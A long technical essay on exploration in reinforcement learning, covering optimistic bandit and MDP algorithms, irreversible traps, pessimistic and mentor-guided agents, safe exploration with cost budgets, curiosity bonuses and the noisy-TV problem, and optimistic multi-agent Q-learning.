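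Suppose an agent has 1,000 pulls to divide between arm A, which gives an average reward of 0.6, and arm B, which gives 0.4. It has already tried each arm ten times. For simplicity, assume that the averages it observes match the true means.

| Pulls of A | Pulls of B | Bound for A | Bound for B | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.775 | 1.575 | A |
| 15 | 10 | 1.560 | 1.575 | B |
| 100 | 42 | 0.972 | 0.974 | B |
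| 870 | 130 | 0.726 | 0.726 | none, the run ends |

The agent keeps going back to B, but less and less often. Its regret, the reward it lost compared with always pulling the best arm, is 130 × 0.2 = 26, whereas alternating between the arms would have lost 100. The regret rises to only about 62 over 10,000 pulls and about 99 over 100,000.

As long as the bounds hold, the best arm's bound is at least its true mean, so the agent pulls a worse arm only if that arm's bound is at least as high. An arm that is worse by Δ can have a bound that high only while its bonus is at least Δ/2, so the agent pulls it at most about 8 log T / Δ² times. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that the proofs for several optimistic algorithms reduce to this one argument. No other rule can improve on this logarithmic growth, except in the constant.

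### From slot machines to whole environments

In a Markov decision process, an action affects both the immediate reward and what the agent can do next, so the agent has to be optimistic about both.

R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced, does this very directly. The agent keeps a model of its environment in which every action it does not yet know well gives the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state where every action gives the maximum reward forever. It computes the best plan in this model and follows it. Once it has taken an action in a given state often enough, it replaces the imaginary entry with the frequencies it observed and plans again.

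Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof relies on the agent learning something when its plan is wrong. If the plan stays within the part of the environment the agent knows, its model is accurate there and the plan is close to optimal. If the plan leads out of that part, the agent will probably soon reach an unfamiliar action and learn from it. The number of actions to learn about is limited, so the number of steps spent learning is polynomial in the size of the task, though it can still be enormous. For a task with 10 states, a planning horizon of 10 steps, rewards up to 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula requires about 64 billion tries of each action in each state.

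Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a much better guarantee with an algorithm called UCRL2. Like the bandit methods that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe, it considers the environments that are consistent with the data, finds the most favourable one, and acts as if it were real. To find it, UCRL2 chooses transition probabilities along with each action. This is close to what the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan does, except that UCRL2 can only choose probabilities that the data have not yet ruled out, and this range narrows as the agent learns. The agent recomputes its plan whenever it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state.

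With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)),

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because the bound grows roughly with the square root of T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the agent therefore earns as much per step as one that knew the environment from the beginning, and there is a limit on what it pays for its education.

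D is the diameter of the environment. For any two states, the quickest policy needs some average number of steps to get from one to the other, and D is the largest such number over all pairs. It matters because an experiment can land the agent in a bad region, and getting back may take up to D steps on average. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there are environments where the regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), so some dependence on D is unavoidable.

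If the agent can enter a state it can never leave, D is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous. The guarantee therefore assumes recoverability, meaning that the agent can always get back. Researchers call environments with this property "communicating" and often use "ergodic" for the same idea, although Jaksch and colleagues reserve "ergodic" for the stronger condition that every policy reaches every state.

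More recent work has only partly relaxed the assumption. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) presents TUCRL, which handles environments whose diameter is infinite because the agent cannot reach some of the listed states. TUCRL does not help with states the agent can enter but not leave. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still assumes a finite diameter, as its title indicates.

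### A lever that works only once

Suppose an agent is in a safe state that gives a reward of 0.5 per step for as long as it stays there. The state contains a lever the agent has never pulled. Pulling it moves the agent permanently to one of two states, one that gives 1 per step and another that gives 0.

An optimistic agent pulls the lever because the best possible reward, 1, is more than the 0.5 it would get otherwise. It does so whether the chance of success, p, is 90 per cent or one in a million, as long as the evidence has not ruled success out. Pulling the lever has an expected return of p, so an agent that maximises expected return pulls it only if p is above 0.5. If p is 0.01 and a hundred optimistic agents each find such a lever, about 99 of them end up with nothing.

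Now suppose the agent could return to the safe state after one step. It would lose only 0.5, once, from a failed pull, while a success would still bring an extra 0.5 on every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that maximises expected return would pull this lever whenever p was above about 1 per cent. Optimism is therefore close to the right policy when the agent can undo its mistakes. It differs from the best choice only when success is very unlikely, and even then the loss is small.

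With the irreversible lever, the agent learns immediately that it was wrong, but it can no longer use that information. A single pull reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 on every remaining step, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

Brafman and Tennenholtz recognized this difficulty, noting that a learner without prior knowledge cannot be expected to guess the right action in a state it will visit only once. They measure a policy by what it earns from the worst starting state. In the world of the bad lever, that standard is zero, and R-max meets it by pulling the lever and earning nothing. Its guarantee still holds but is worthless there. They add that their results are mainly of interest where the agent can get from any state to any other.

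*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes most algorithms with regret guarantees as assuming that no mistake is final. Under that assumption, an agent can ignore risk and try every possible behaviour, because it can always make up for the losses later.

### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even a standard much weaker than low regret is dangerous.

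They scale values so that 1 means receiving the maximum reward for ever. Let V*(h) be the best value that any policy could achieve after the history h, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any accuracy. Some of these environments change over time, and some contain traps. A weaker version of the definition requires the gap to vanish only on average over time.

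The comparison starts from the agent's current position. An agent that has pulled the bad lever counts as optimal, because the best value still available is 0 and it gets 0. An agent can therefore meet the standard after any disaster, as long as it eventually makes the best of its position.

The theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption: in the true environment, no course of action makes the agent's value approach 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward repeatedly, but it can't come close to receiving it all the time.

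An agent has a button that has done nothing in 1,000 presses, and it decides never to press it again. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the true one, except that the 1,001st press brings the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments until that press, so it gives up on the button in the second one as well. There, the best available value is 1 whenever the agent could press the button, but by the No Heaven assumption the agent's own value stays below 1 by at least a fixed margin, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

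An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore press the button a 1,001st time, and the same argument applies to the 1,002nd. Cohen and colleagues prove this for any computable way of behaving, over any number of steps, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. They call it the Try Everything Lemma.

Suppose opportunities keep arising in which some sequence of actions would cause a given event, such as the agent's own destruction, with probability at least ε. The agent will try that sequence infinitely often. Its chance of getting through n attempts without causing the event is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Even if ε is 0.001, the chance of avoiding the event for 5,000 attempts is below 1 per cent.

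This gives the theorem that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has recurring, recognisable opportunities to give it even a small fixed chance of happening. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call inaccessibility "incapacitation". They compare it to psychiatric hospitals keeping pens away from patients, and argue that an agent in the real world that can no longer find any way to destroy itself has lost most of its ability to do anything.

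These agents may be almost certain that the button won't work. But the standard requires them to keep testing absurdly favourable possibilities, so they run the same risks as an optimistic agent.

### Does the theorem apply to real agents?

Taken literally, the theorem covers few agents that anyone could build. Cohen and colleagues discuss three that meet the standard, called Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent, and all of them keep beliefs about every computable environment, which no real computer can do exactly. The theorem also gives no time limit for the destruction it predicts, which could come long after a real machine has worn out. And the proof no longer works if the designer rules out worlds where the 1,001st press opens heaven.

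The theorem does not apply to most ordinary exploration methods. Cohen and colleagues note that upper confidence bounds have no obvious extension to environments that might not be finite Markov decision processes. Another common method, acting at random on a shrinking share of steps, can miss effects that appear only at ever longer intervals. Neither method is asymptotically optimal in general, as the theorem requires.

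They fall into traps for the simpler reason that the lever illustrates. Cohen and colleagues say it is well known that agents designed for low regret in recoverable environments get caught when traps exist. The theorem shows that even a much weaker guarantee will not protect an agent if that guarantee has to hold in every computable environment.

An agent can avoid this problem by giving up the guarantee. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing out for ever. An agent that maximises its expected return under its beliefs can make the same choice.

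Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else pays 0 for ever. The agent starts out thinking that "for ever" has probability one half and that the action already pays 1 with probability one quarter. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the unknown action once at the start gives a scaled value of

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875,

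which is better than the 0.5 from never trying it. But if the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying. If the action starts to pay at step 5,000, the agent will never find out.

This agent is only as careful as its initial beliefs make it. If it starts out convinced that unfamiliar levers are usually good, it will still pull them.

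### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it needs to learn something, a mentor chooses the action. The mentor could be a person or an existing program, and need not be good at the task, but it must be trusted not to cause the disaster in question.

Mentee is more likely to ask the mentor when it expects to learn more from asking, measured by how far its beliefs about the environment and the mentor would shift. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of asking goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, provided that its planning horizon doesn't keep growing over time.

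Mentee was tested on a 10 by 10 grid. Some squares held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, and about as many held traps that gave a reward of −30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor, Inq, BayesExp or the Thompson sampling agent. The last three all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps.

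These were approximate versions of the agents that planned only six steps ahead, so the danger does not depend on unlimited computing power. But about a fifth of the squares were traps, the penalty was thirty times the best reward, and the mentor knew where every trap was. The experiment shows that Mentee's method can work, but not how often exploration would be fatal elsewhere, or how Mentee would do with a mentor who sometimes makes mistakes.

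Mentee's guarantee also has a gap, because it covers only exploration. When Mentee uses what it has learned, it maximises expected reward, and it can still walk into a trap if it generalises badly from its experience.

### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose a pessimistic agent instead. The agent ranks its models of the world from most to least probable and selects them in that order until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models.

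Applied to the lever, a 95 per cent pessimist (β = 0.95) must consider the bad outcome unless the chance of success is above 95 per cent. The table shows the average reward per step for three kinds of agent if their beliefs about the lever are correct:

| Agent | Pulls the lever if p is above | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Maximises expected return | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
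| 95 per cent pessimist | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The pessimist never loses its safe income here, but it gives up nearly half of what it could have earned when p is 0.9.

Such an agent would learn little on its own, so Cohen and Hutter also give it a mentor. The agent tends to defer when, under a plausible guess about the world and the mentor, the mentor could do much better than the agent's worst case. It always defers when that worst case is zero. As with Mentee, the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

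The main safety result of "Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" is that, for any event that has never happened before, within broad limits on how hard it is to recognise, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers do not have to describe the event, or even think of it.

The proof closely mirrors that of the Try Everything Lemma. For any event, there is a model that agrees with the true world until the event happens and gives zero reward ever after. Until the event happens, no evidence can count against this model any more than against the truth. If β is close enough to 1, the model stays among those the agent considers, and causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. An asymptotically optimal agent, by contrast, has to act on the possibility that the event leads to very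 high reward.

How close β must be to 1 depends on w, the probability the agent initially gave to the model in which the event ruins everything. The chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most (1 − β)/w. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound below 1 per cent requires the agent to plan for the worst across more than 99.999999 per cent of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control would ease this problem.

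Cohen and Hutter's agent can be run only with very simple sets of models. Since it cannot tell harmful novelties from useful ones, it avoids both unless the mentor tries them first. It can still do more than copy the mentor. In one example, heads pays 1, tails pays 0.5 and the mentor flips a fair coin, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

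### Optimism where mistakes are cheap

As a compromise, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has suggested that an agent be optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty it can resolve only with heavy loss. An agent following this rule would pull the reversible lever and leave the irreversible one alone until it had a safer way to learn about it.

The rule assumes that the agent can tell the two levers apart before touching either. Kosoy sketches a solution in which the agent starts with some actions it already knows are safe and uses what it learns from them to identify more. Whether the agent ever learns enough to act well then depends on where it starts. In earlier work, which Cohen and colleagues describe, Kosoy used a mentor to supply the missing knowledge. That agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action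 there, and its total regret is finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

*Learning When Not to Learn* presents a cautious algorithm that needs no mentor and can abstain from acting, in a setting where a single action can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The algorithm's average loss goes to zero as long as the situations it faces come from the same fixed distribution. This is possible only because abstaining is safe, so the designers must at least provide a safe way to abstain.

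*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that combines optimism and pessimism and can control a real machine. SOOPER measures harm as a cost, separate from reward, and gives the agent a budget for the expected total cost of each episode. It starts with a cautious policy, from a simulator or old data, that stays within the budget but may perform poorly.

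SOOPER keeps a running total of the cost as the agent acts. Before each action, it makes a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes that action and then hands control to the cautious policy. If the running total plus this estimate is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. For example, ignoring discounting, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the agent could take an action with an estimated further cost of 5 but not one with 7.

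SOOPER is optimistic only when planning. It trains its exploring policy inside a learned model of the environment, with a bonus for exploring situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. A simulated run ends wherever the cautious policy would have stepped in, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have gone on to collect. This encourages the agent to find routes that are better than the cautious policy's and safe enough to finish. As the model improves, the pessimistic cost estimates fall and the cautious policy steps in less often.

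Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode of training, and that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the environment is regular enough to learn from limited data. In simulation, they tested it on five tasks where the cautious policy had trained under the wrong physics. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five and performed at least as well as any rival that also stayed within it. It also succeeded on a task with only camera images as input. In five separate training runs on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy without exceeding the budget.

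The proof assumes a cautious policy whose expected cost, from every state, is no higher than that of the best permitted policy. This may be reasonable for a race car with a good simulator, but finding such a policy could be the hardest part of the problem in an unfamiliar environment. The budget also limits expected cost, so it can allow a small chance of a very costly crash. Wendl and colleagues list stricter limits on particular states as future work.

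SOOPER also learns in episodes, with a reset after each one, which makes traps much easier to recover from. If someone returned the agent to the safe state every morning, it would lose at most a day's income even if it pulled the bad lever. Wendl and colleagues leave open the case of an agent that must learn from a single run without resets.

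## Curiosity bonuses and the noisy television

An agent that explores whatever is least familiar needs a way to measure familiarity. In a bandit, it can count how often it has pulled each arm. In larger tasks, designers often turn visit counts into an exploration bonus, such as 1/√n for the nth visit to a state, and add it to the task's reward. Bonuses matter most when the task's rewards are rare, because an agent that acts at random may never find a reward to learn from.

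Counting breaks down when the agent sees the world through a camera or plays a video game from the screen, since it may never see exactly the same image twice. A common substitute is prediction error. The agent trains a network to predict what it will see next, and the bonus is the size of the network's mistake. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use

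bonus = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

where xₜ is the image at step t and aₜ is the action. The function φ turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and f predicts the features of the next image. Predictions are usually poor in new places and improve as the agent returns, so the bonus should fade much as one based on counts would.

A curiosity bonus fades only if the agent can learn to predict what it sees. Using the bonus therefore assumes a helpful world, where the agent can learn from whatever surprises it.

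In video games, seeking novelty often leads to progress. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the curiosity bonus alone in 54 environments, without showing them the score or telling them when a game had ended. With one choice of features, the curious agents outscored randomly acting ones in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and an agent playing Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. The researchers suggest that designers tend to arrange games so that players who seek novelty also advance.

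### A corridor and a screen

Suppose an agent describes each view by a single number. A corridor is always 10, and a screen shows random images that are 6 or 14 with equal probability. In each place, the agent predicts the average of the numbers it has seen there, counting an initial guess of 0 as one of them. Its bonus is the squared error of that prediction.

| Visit | Corridor | Screen, on average | Count bonus, either place |
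|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 116 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 25 | 45 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 30.7 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 4 | 22.6 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 18.4 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 16.2 | 0.10 |

The best prediction for the screen is 10, which is always wrong by 4, so the average bonus there never falls below 16. An agent that always goes where the expected bonus is higher visits the corridor twice and then stays at the screen for good.

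The agent would stay at the screen even if it knew about a new corridor six steps away. Walking there through familiar places would mean giving up 6 × 16 = 96 in bonuses from the screen. Only the first two visits to the corridor would earn more than the screen, by 84 and 9, for a total gain of 93, and the agent would still have to walk back.

### The television in the maze

Researchers had known about this problem since the early 1990s, mostly as a thought experiment about an agent watching static on a television. Burda and colleagues had not seen it in their game experiments, so they set out to reproduce it. Their agent started in one room of a nine-room 3D maze and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest away. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. The agent never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but with one it typically learned to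 reach the goal every time.

They then added a television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. They report that the television "drastically slows down learning" with both kinds of features they tried, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when trained for long enough. They show the size of the effect only as learning curves.

A better-measured case occurred by accident in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, the researchers expected curiosity to work there because the game is largely deterministic. But to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, they used a controller that sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the new one. An agent at the edge of a room could not predict whether its next step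 would take it across, so it went back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no curiosity bonus averaged 2,497.

### Four repairs

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) had already proposed a way to keep irrelevant noise out of the features. A network learns to identify the action the agent took between two consecutive images. The resulting inverse-dynamics features tend to keep what the agent can affect and drop the rest, such as a screen that changes by itself. This doesn't help if the agent holds the remote control, as it did in the maze, because the agent's actions then affect the picture.

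*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent with these features that got stuck without any added television. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car around a maze, and the banks move at random whenever the car leaves and returns. The agent kept leaving and returning while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it could not predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze, so the score was a misleading measure of its exploration.

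Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced random network distillation in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. With this method, the agent predicts something that doesn't depend on chance. A network with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to produce the same numbers from the same image. In the example, the agent would soon learn the right answers for both 6 and 14, and the screen would stop being rewarding. With this bonus, agents averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human average of 4,753.

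A screen with enough different images still defeats random network distillation, because each image is new. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents playing Mario and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next frame with random photographs, and both random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features were vulnerable. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that the method depends on how designers initialise the random network, and that the bonus eventually disappears as the second network learns to generalise. The bonus also did little for long-term planning. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to save two keys that it could use immediately for a reward, and agents with the bonus rarely saved them.

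Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own method separates noise from ignorance. Their network predicts both the next image and how much that image is likely to vary, and the agent receives

bonus = squared error − η · predicted variance.

If η is 1 and the network has learned that the screen's variance is 16, the hundredth visit to the screen earns about 0.2 instead of 16.2. In grid worlds with four and six rooms, adding a television that the agent could switch on greatly reduced the number of states visited by an ordinary curious agent, but hardly affected the number visited by one that subtracts the learned variance. The method's weakness is its variance estimate, which, according to the paper, can be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where a curious agent most needs it.

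The remaining approach is to reward learning progress, meaning the improvement in the agent's predictions. The idea dates from 1991, and Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give a version for large networks:

bonus = g(oₜ, aₜ) − log MSE(oₜ₊₁, f(oₜ, aₜ))

Here oₜ is the agent's observation, f is its current prediction model, and MSE is mean squared error. A second network, g, estimates what the logarithm of the error would have been before the model's latest update. In the example, the logarithm of the expected error falls by 0.21 in the corridor between the ninth and tenth visits, but by only 0.02 at the screen, so the corridor becomes more rewarding.

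Hou and colleagues show that the simpler method of saving the old model and comparing the two errors directly can produce a negative bonus even when the model has learned something. They prove that a bonus based on the old model's average error is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained about the model's parameters, and that the bonus is zero exactly when nothing has been learned. The proof assumes Gaussian noise that is independent from one observation to the next.

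One of their tests used a simulated car in a valley. They divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In a noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random readings. These are averages over five runs:

| Source of the bonus | Regions visited, no noise | Regions visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
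| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Noise reduced exploration least for learning progress, but without noise, four of the six other methods explored more than it did. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because its results varied by about 15 points. In a 3D maze with 2,176 positions, learning progress visited the most positions both with a wall of flickering pixels (1,434) and with random photographs that the agent could trigger (1,340). In the maze without noise, a method that rewards distance from places already visited did slightly better.

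Learning progress still doesn't measure whether what the agent learns is useful. An agent can earn a bonus for learning a pattern irrelevant to its task, and it gets no bonus for an important pattern that its network is too weak to learn.

### An alarm that may never ring

These experiments mostly measure how much of an environment an agent visits. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask instead whether an agent that maximises its bonus perfectly would collect the best available evidence about the world. Their example is a machine whose alarm may go off once, at a time the agent cannot predict, or never.

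At the start, the agent chooses either to inspect or to play, and it cannot switch later. If it inspects, the machine's display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then goes dark. If it plays, the display keeps responding to its button presses with digits and colours, following a random rule that the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

Inspecting is a better way to learn than playing. An agent that inspects still hears the alarm, and it can simulate the display it gave up because it knows the rule. If it plays instead, it cannot reconstruct the answer it skipped. The alarm could still ring after any length of silence, so any method of guessing the answer is wrong at least half the time in some possible world.

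Several familiar bonuses nevertheless favour playing. One counts how often each of the machine's four signals has appeared and gives 1/√n for the nth appearance. An agent that inspects sees almost nothing but the blank signal afterwards and earns about 20 in bonuses over 100 steps. An agent that keeps pressing the right play button sees three signals regularly and earns about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection. A bonus for surprising observations has the same effect. So does a bonus for empowerment, the agent's influence over what it will observe, because the display responds to the buttons.

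A bonus for information gain favours inspection over listening if the agent counts rewards over a fixed number of steps or gives later rewards less weight. If the agent cares only about the undiscounted total over an endless run, both modes earn the same bonus. The agent starts out with a probability of one half that the alarm will never ring, and it considers each further step of delay half as likely as the one before. That is two bits of uncertainty, and listening eventually resolves all of it. After ten checks without a ring, the probability that the alarm will ever ring is 1 in 1,025.

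So under these beliefs, skipping the inspection mainly wastes time. It looks much worse by Viteri and colleagues' standard, which requires good evidence in every possible world, including those where the alarm rings after a million steps. Their results also concern policies that maximise each bonus exactly, which a real learning algorithm may not find.

Some ways of measuring what an agent learns can also lead it to choose the option that teaches it less. For example, one option might reveal four unknown bits at once, while another reveals three of them, one at a time. If the bonus adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the four bits earn 1.875 and the three earn 3, so the agent chooses the three. Information gain is 4 for the first option and 3 for the second, so an agent rewarded for it would choose the four bits.

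### Wasted time and danger

A badly designed curiosity bonus usually wastes the agent's time. Mavor-Parker and colleagues call televisions "stochastic traps", but the agent can leave one at any moment, and some agents in the maze eventually did. The choice in the alarm example is permanent, but the agent loses only information.

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, the agents often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach, so the agents had seen few of them and the bonus there stayed high.

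The agents had little reason to avoid dying, because their future bonuses continued after a game over. Burda and colleagues chose this design, arguing that an agent that expects no bonuses after death might be too cautious to explore. In their earlier study, curious agents tended to avoid dying, but only because it returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. A robot gets no such restart, and its first fall down a flight of stairs would be surprising enough to earn a large bonus. In a world with traps, a curious agent therefore needs a separate limit on harm, such as SOOPER's budget.

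### Bonuses for novel reasoning

Developers often train language models on mathematics problems by rewarding only a correct final answer, and the models can settle into repetitive ways of reasoning. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) add a bonus for novelty. They point out that the environment here is deterministic, because the next state is always the text so far plus the word the model has just written.

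Long texts rarely repeat exactly, so the researchers estimate counts with random coin flips. Each time the model reaches a state, they label it with 20 random values of +1 or −1 and train a second network to predict the labels. The second network's best prediction for a state visited n times is the average of the n sets of flips. The average square of those outputs is about 1/n, so a state with four visits gives roughly 0.25. Because the network generalises, similar passages share a count.

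The model can create its own version of the noisy television by writing rare characters, pointless code or meaningless repetition, all of which may look novel. Zhang and colleagues therefore filter the bonus. On mathematics problems, they keep bonuses only for the 30 per cent of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest bonuses in each answer, discard isolated spikes, and remove bonuses for content unrelated to solving the problem.

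They also limit the size of the bonus. Their training method, GRPO, scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. The bonus can raise an above-average score by at most half, and can cancel at most half of a below-average one. A wrong answer that scores below average therefore stays below average, however original it is.

They trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy of single answers and the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 8 to 256 attempts, depending on the set:

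| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 40.5% | 65.2% |
| Bonus without the filter for irrelevant content | 38.9% | 63.8% |
| Bonus without the other two filters | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| Bonus with all filters | 42.2% | 67.4% |

(Zhang and colleagues print 65.8 for the first figure in the last column, but their results for the six sets average 65.2.)

The gain in average accuracy is small but appears in all six sets. The gain in problems solved at least once is less certain because it comes entirely from two competition sets of 30 problems each, where the model with the bonus solved four more problems in total. In a separate test on writing database queries, the bonus raised accuracy from 60.7 to 63.0 per cent on the kind of databases used in training and from 74.7 to 78.0 per cent on a different benchmark.

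Without the filter for irrelevant content, the bonus did more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues note that this filter can vary by task. In mathematics without external tools, for example, they exclude any Python code the model writes. The designers therefore have to know in advance which kinds of novelty are worthless.

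## Game partners who are expected to play their part

When an agent works in a team, its reward depends on its teammates as well as on chance. A teammate may still be learning, have unfamiliar habits, or be slow. Many programs assume the teammate will do its part in the best joint plan anyway. This can work very well when the teammate runs the same program, but badly when the teammate is a person.

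All players in the games below receive the same reward, so a partner can let the agent down but has nothing to gain by it.

### Blaming a teammate for bad results

Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a small game called the climbing game to show why a learner might need to think well of its teammate. Two players each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the table:

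| | Column player: A | Column player: B | Column player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row player: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row player: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is for both to play A. But suppose each player learns alone, sees only its own choices and payoffs, and values each choice by its average payoff. While both are still choosing at random, the row player averages −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C. C also has the highest average for the column player, so both move to C. The row player then finds that B yields 6 against C, and once it has switched to B, the column player finds that B yields 7. Both then stay with B, because a player who tries A alone gets −30.

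Both players calculated correctly. A is a bad choice when the partner plays at random, but the partner would not have kept playing at random.

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced, solves this by ignoring bad results. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q of the value of each action in each state. After each action it computes δ, the amount by which the result was better or worse than the estimate, and updates

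Q ← Q + αδ,

where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. The distributed version makes this update only when δ is positive. The theory is that if an action once paid well and now pays badly, the teammate must have done something different, and will learn not to.

In the climbing game, both players learn that A can yield a reward of 11, while B never yields more than 7 and C never more than 6. Each assumes the other will play its part, so both choose A, which makes the assumption correct and gives them 11 every time.

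The players need an extra rule for ties. If both playing B also gave a payoff of 11, one player might choose A and the other B. Each player therefore stores the action that last improved its best estimate, and since both see the same payoffs at the same time, their stored actions match. Amato (2026) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that with this rule the method converges on the best joint policy, provided that both players see the full state and the game involves no chance.

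The optimist also needs a teammate that learns. Suppose the teammate plays B in 99 rounds out of 100 and A in the other, and never changes this pattern. Once the optimist has learned that A can yield 11, it will always choose A and average −29.6 per round, whereas always choosing B would average 6.6.

Random payoffs cause a similar failure. In the partly random version of the climbing game, two players who both choose B receive 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is 7, but an optimistic learner keeps only the 14 and so prefers B to the certain 11 from A. Both players settle on B and receive 4 less per round on average than they would from A. FF-Replan made the same mistake when it put "roll a six" in its plan. As Amato points out, distributed Q-learning cannot distinguish bad luck from a teammate's bad choice, so it treats a lucky payoff as one the team can get every time.

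### Forgiving less, or forgiving for a while

Hysteretic Q-learning keeps some of the optimism. It uses the learning rate α when a result is better than expected and a smaller rate β when it is worse, so bad results count for less. With β = 0 the agent ignores bad results, and with β = α it is an ordinary averaging learner.

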